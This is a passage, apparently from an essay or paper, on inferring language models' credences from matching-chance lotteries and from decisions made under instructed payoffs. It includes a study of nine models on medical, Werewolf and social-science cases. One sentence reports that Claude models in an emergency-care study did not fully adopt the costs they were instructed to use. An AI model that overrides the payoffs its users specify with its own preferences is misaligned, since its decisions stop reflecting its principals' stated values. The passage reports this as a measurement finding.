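If a model avoids unknown odds, its matching chances will understate its credences. Suppose a model finds any credence between 0.25 and 0.45 reasonable for our horse and, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, values each bet by the least favourable credence in that range. Its matching chance is then 0.25 for a ticket on the horse and 0.55 for a ticket against it. An observer who used only the first matching chance would report a credence of 0.25, although the middle of the range is 0.35.

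She can notice the problem by measuring both tickets, since 0.25 and 0.55 add up to 0.8 instead of 1. How to correct it is less clear. Subtracting the second matching chance from 1 gives the upper end of the range, 0.45, and she can then report the whole range or its midpoint. Rescaling the two matching chances to add up to 1 gives about 0.31 for a win. Which correction to use depends on why the model avoids unknown odds, which her measurements don't establish.

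It is hard to say how large the problem is, partly because the models won only on red. A model whose credence in drawing red from the unknown urn was slightly below one half would prefer the known urn even without ambiguity aversion. It might have a reason for that credence, because someone who fixes the winning colour in advance could have filled the unknown urn with the other colour. Ellsberg's contradiction arises only when an agent prefers the known urn for bets on each colour.

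The experiment also measured how often the models preferred the known urn, but not how much. Tak and colleagues took each model's most likely output at every step instead of sampling, so even a tiny preference can produce the same answer every time. A model that would switch if the known urn held 24 red balls has a matching chance just below 0.5, and the observer could safely ignore the difference from 0.5. A model that would switch only at 10 red balls has a matching chance of about 0.2. To tell these models apart, a researcher would have to vary the number of red balls in the known urn, then repeat the test with black as the winning colour. The strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently from these small ones.

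Helzner's method can't detect ambiguity aversion, although one of his tasks used urns. If a model avoids an urn because its contents are unknown, the fit may produce pessimistic credences about that urn. If no credences can produce the pattern, the fit lowers α, which treats the pattern as noise. The estimates therefore mix the model's credences with its attitude to unknown odds and with noise.

### Credences from instructed payoffs

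An observer can also look for a model's credences without lotteries. If she tells the model the penalty for each kind of mistake, she can use those payoffs to try to solve for the credence. This is closer to de Finetti's method of inferring credences from money prices than to Anscombe and Aumann's method. Smolin and Wilder used instructed payoffs this way and also asked directly about probability.

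They studied nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a certain player in a transcript of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is a werewolf
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for decisions under four cut-offs, each expressed in three equivalent ways:

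| Screen if the probability is at least | Cost of a missed case compared with a false alarm | Bet on the patient having the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times | win 2 points or lose 1 |
| 20% | 4 times | win 4 points or lose 1 |
| 10% | 9 times | win 9 points or lose 1 |
| 5% | 19 times | win 19 points or lose 1 |

A bet that wins r points or loses 1 is worth accepting if the credence in winning is above 1/(r + 1). The formula from the diagnosis study gives the same threshold when a missed case is r times as bad as a false alarm.

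Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case by a single hidden number z, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They assume that its numerical reports vary at random around z, and that it is more likely to say yes when z is higher. For each decision prompt,

log odds of yes = b × (log odds of z − log odds of t)

where t is the threshold at which the model says yes half the time, and b shows how sharply it switches. If t = 0.2 and b = 3, the model says yes about 8% of the time when z = 0.1 and 83% of the time when z = 0.3.

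The test is whether a z inferred from some answers predicts others. The main analysis used z inferred from the three probability questions to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers and usually put cases in the right order. They were much less accurate for weak models, whose decisions depended only loosely on z. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves barely changed the accuracy, so one number per case seems to be enough.

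An even harder test was to predict decisions in a new area, with a new way of expressing the cut-off, or both. The researchers could not fit a separate threshold for each prompt, so they used the one stated in the instructions and allowed only a general adjustment. For the best models, the predictions still explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. Predictions for weak models lost much more accuracy, which suggests that these models handled each type of question differently.

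These further tests matter because a simple formula can predict choices without describing any beliefs. Freedman and Toni also predicted most of their models' choices, but their formula used weights on attributes such as a drug's safety and contained no credences. The number that Smolin and Wilder inferred acts more like a credence, because it predicts how a model will respond when the payoffs change.

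Smolin and Wilder also checked whether a model's decisions contained information about the truth that z left out. For capable models, they contained very little. This looks better than the result in the diagnosis study, where the reported probability left out some of this information for every model and task. But Smolin and Wilder inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decision they were checking, which made their test easier to pass.

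### What the payoffs have to do

The study shows that a single number can organise a capable model's judgments and decisions without requiring the model to believe any stated odds. But the scale of z comes from the model's own reports, so a model that always doubled the probabilities it reported would also double z and the fitted thresholds.

Instructed payoffs help check whether a model's reported credences are on the right scale. If a model reports its credences accurately and adopts the payoffs, its fitted thresholds should match the instructed ones. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds came closest to matching. A model that reported double its credences could match them equally well only if it also changed the payoffs to compensate. It would have to treat a missed case as 9 times as bad as a false alarm when told 4 times, and as 19 times as bad when told 9. It would also have to misapply the cut-offs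 stated directly as probabilities. The simpler explanation is that the model acts on the probabilities it reports.

The check can fail, as it did for the weaker models that were reluctant to bet. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain their reluctance, so the models aren't necessarily confused. Suppose a model weights losses twice as heavily as gains. It will then accept a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 only when its credence is above 2/(4 + 2), or one third, instead of 20%. An observer who took the instructed payoffs at face value would infer too low a credence from its refusals.

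An observer who uses instructed payoffs must assume that the agent accepts the stated values, whereas Anscombe and Aumann assume that it accepts the stated odds. A model may accept stated values more readily, because a cost given in a prompt doesn't contradict its information about the world. But the cost may conflict with the model's own preferences, and the Claude models in the study of emergency care did not fully adopt the instructed costs.

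The observer also can't learn the model's own utilities from instructed payoffs, since she supplied them. She has to ask a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, without stating odds or costs in the prompt. If the model switches to yes at z = 0.25, it acts as if a missed case were three times as bad as a false alarm. She would then have found probability first and utility second, which is Savage's order. Her estimate of the model's priorities is only as accurate as z is as a measure of its credence, and the model might answer by following medical guidelines, whatever its own priorities.

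A researcher could use both methods on the same cases. She would first estimate a model's credence that a patient has kidney disease from its reports and from its decisions with instructed payoffs. Then she would offer it a choice between a prize if the patient has the disease and a stated chance of the same prize, and find the matching chance. If both methods gave 0.35, this would be good evidence that the model took the stated odds at face value, at least for that kind of lottery. If the matching chance was 0.25 instead, she could repeat the measurement with a prize that the model wins if the patient is healthy. A result of 0.55 would point to a dislike of unknown odds. A result of 0.75 would suggest that the model discounted the stated chances, or that its reports and its decisions with instructed payoffs had overstated its credence.
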